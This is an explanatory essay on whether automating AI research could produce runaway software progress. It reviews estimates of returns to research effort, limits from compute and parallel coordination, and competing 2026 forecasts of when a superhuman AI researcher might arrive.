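| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
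| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

Even with r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, so a loop that eventually slows down could still produce a year of very fast progress. With r at 3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation gives infinitely good software after about 82 days. That can't happen, because r has to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the chips.

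A parallelisation penalty weakens both the acceleration and the slowdown, but does not move the threshold between them. With λ at 0.4, each doubling takes 83% as long as the last when r is 3, compared with 63% without the penalty. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 13% longer than the last, instead of 35%.

The loop also needs the AI systems that do research to become both more numerous and more capable. Tadepalli models these two changes separately. If AI systems only get cheaper to run, more of them can work, but people still have to do the tasks that AI can't, and this limits progress. If AI systems only get more capable, their number stays fixed, and in the Jones equation a fixed workforce can't sustain exponential progress.

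### How Forethought estimates r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought have made the most detailed attempt to work out which side of the threshold AI is on. Their 2025 analysis considers what happens once AI can do every task in AI research, assuming that hardware stops improving.

The workforce would already be very large by then, because the chips that train a model can run many copies of it. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, while generating one takes about two. Chips that spent 90 days training a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate up to 45 trillion in the next 90 days, or 5.8 million a second. That is enough to run about 580,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Forethought estimates that hundreds of thousands of copies could run today, and many millions within a few years.

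These copies might add little at first. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But Forethought expects efficiency gains to cut that thinking time quickly. It roughly guesses that software's doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two months.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r, which Forethought estimates by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. It uses Erdil and colleagues' estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and chess, along with two for older kinds of software: 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. As a broader check, it compares the 28% annual improvement in the typical algorithm for large datasets with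 growth of about 7% in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of roughly 4, though Forethought warns against relying on this figure.

The rest of the estimate relies on judgement. Forethought thinks r could be up to twice as high once it includes gains that multiply with better training methods, such as models that think faster. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly double it again. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which Forethought cuts to 0.5 to 2 because researchers would no longer get more chips for experiments. These adjustments are as large as most of the differences between the estimates they adjust, so the data only loosely constrain the final range. The vision estimate also measures the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running one.

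Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way. It discusses two obstacles in detail.

A fixed supply of compute may limit research. Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can be very informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Forethought concedes that its historical data may be too favourable to its case. As computers grew more powerful, researchers kept reaching new scales where nobody had yet looked for improvements, so they could find the easy ones first. With fixed hardware, they would stop reaching new scales.

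The other obstacle is that training a new model takes months. Developers could shorten training by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run took two months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into ten months. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That conclusion depends on efficiency rising fast enough to shorten every run and improve every model, which is close to assuming that r stays high.

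### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Forethought's formula assumes that adding AI researchers speeds up research, however many there already are. Trammell disputes this, arguing that a field can use only so much research effort at any moment, as in the earlier example of the robot factory.

This limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, which means anything that helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once instead of one after another on the real production line. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents would also count. Progress then depends on whichever is smaller, the research effort available or the effort that current technology can use.

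AI research can't avoid the limit by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter were a single bit, the model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a device that stored them all would be vastly larger than the observable universe. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, often one after another. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner.

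Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how quickly parallelisation technology improves:

- **At least as fast as research effort grows.** The ceiling never matters, and the usual result holds.
- **More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier.** Progress still runs away, but it takes longer.
- **Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the rate of progress once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

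A simplified example shows how much this matters. It uses the r = 3 column in the table above, where each doubling of efficiency takes 1.26 times as much work as the last, and assumes the ceiling is already the limiting factor.

| Rise in the ceiling with each software doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2× | 63% |
| 1.5× | 84% |
| 1.26× | 100% |

The same r therefore leads to an explosion in the top row and steady progress in the bottom row. If Trammell is right, an r above 1 is necessary for a software explosion but doesn't guarantee one.

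Replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling sharply, since copies of a model should be easier to coordinate. Trammell also lists ways for AI to speed up research without adding researchers. Each AI could get better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. AIs doing research presumably wouldn't leave to found competitors, and developers could eventually train them to think in more varied ways than people do. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence isn't enough to tell whether or when it will.

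Trammell's proposed experiment, which would give the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents, could measure the ceiling. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes. In the closest existing experiment, agents rebuilt a document converter, and adding agents beyond 128 helped little. That experiment used only one set of tools, so it can't show how quickly better tools would raise the ceiling.

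### Two corrections that nearly cancel

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives two reasons to revise r, and they point in opposite directions.

Several estimates of r assume that AI software improves 3× a year, while Ho's best guess is 10×. If research effort grew no faster than previously thought, r must rise in proportion to software's growth rate, by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. An r of 1 would become 2.1, well above the threshold.

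But some of the measured improvement came from training a few old designs with more compute, which needed little new research. In models of the loop, all the improvement comes from research, so they overstate what extra researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. In the experiments by Gundlach's team, efficiency doubled every 7 months when compute kept growing and every 13 months at a fixed scale. Counting only the fixed-scale gains would cut r from 2.1 to about 1.1.

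This calculation is crude, because Ho's 10× includes data and post-training and the experiments don't. But it shows that the two corrections could easily leave r close to 1, where small errors determine whether the calculation predicts runaway progress.

Ho concluded that an explosion is less likely than he had thought. He argues that large gains without larger training runs are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found more of them already. Highly capable AI researchers might find them anyway, and if better data is the main source of progress, they might not need larger runs. Ho puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%. Davidson's estimate for a similar event is not very different, at 10% to 40%.

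### Loops that include chips and money

In practice, hardware will improve too. AI could help design chips, and revenue from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one area of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Together, these feedback loops can produce runaway growth even if a single one would not. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years.

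By contrast, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a model based on US economic history and find that automation accelerates growth, but "remarkably" slowly, because the tasks that people still do hold back everything else. They call their numbers very preliminary. The disagreement between the two papers depends partly on how soon machines could take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth if automation spreads quickly enough.

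### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. In November 2026, the group concluded that something like this scenario would probably happen, on roughly the schedule it described.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect this to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. This is close to the definition of superhuman machine intelligence, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before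 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Two of these refer to research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

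| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress runs away | Some time in 2027 |
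| The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7× speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback loop and usually starts from a higher estimate of AI's current research taste than the simple trend does. The date moves later if the model must also match a speedup of only 1.2× in May.

Agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, and several extrapolate trends that cover only a few months. For example, the share of research that Anthropic's model leads rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Different curves could fit such a short series and reach 100% at very different times.

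The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Then Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Quickly, There's No Time*. It is reasonable to change a forecast after surprising evidence, but this three-year shift was mainly due to one report, so later evidence could reverse it.

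### Early automation doesn't guarantee an explosion

METR's findings bear on how soon AI will automate research and on whether progress will then run away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions. The report clearly points to earlier automation, in his view, but it is weaker evidence about the loop, which he divides into stages:

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because labour seems to have grown a great deal during about two years' worth of progress on the index.
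- **More labour increases total research effort.** This looks only slightly stronger. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour does help, but compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
- **More research effort makes AI more capable.** This looks a bit stronger, since some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

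Davidson argues that if AI did not cause the acceleration, forecasters should put more weight on the last link, because ordinary research must have become more productive unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. He concludes that the loop "could still go either way", and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

### Reasons to expect later dates

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most direct reply to the AI Futures Project. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later grew doubtful.

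Tadepalli argues that AI could become superhuman at AI research without soon becoming superhuman at everything else. Other fields may need data that developers can't collect quickly, or involve tasks where success is hard to define. METR studied only AI research, so its report isn't evidence that the step from there to superhuman ability in other fields will be short. This is probably the best argument against the 35% to 65% forecast, because it holds even if METR is entirely right about Anthropic.

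Tadepalli also thinks experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that if experiment compute were twice its usual trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. AI's contribution would then be smaller than 1.7×, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its experiment compute grew.

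The speedups that Anthropic's staff report seem implausible to Tadepalli as well. If AI made every researcher work seven times as fast, the same model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up only 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speedup of about 1.3× per researcher and 1.10× to 1.12× for overall progress. However, the OpenAI question compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true gain is probably higher, but not by much.

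Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence against runaway progress. The company reported no significant speedup from AI, yet its latest public models are much closer to its rivals' than its models were six months earlier. If better internal models gave the leaders a growing advantage, Google should have fallen further behind. But as Tadepalli acknowledges, public models don't show how far ahead the others are internally.

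In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects to forecasts based on benchmarks, which mostly use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. These data are good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, but they are a less reliable measure of growth because researchers gave agents harder work as the year went on. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where the acceleration seems to be greatest.

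Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in how fast it accelerates can change the date a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than months.

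Recent experience is a reason not to push the dates back too far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. But a forecaster could do well over those 18 months by correctly extending existing trends. Predicting a superhuman machine in 2027 also requires judging how the loop will behave once people are no longer part of it, which nobody has yet observed.
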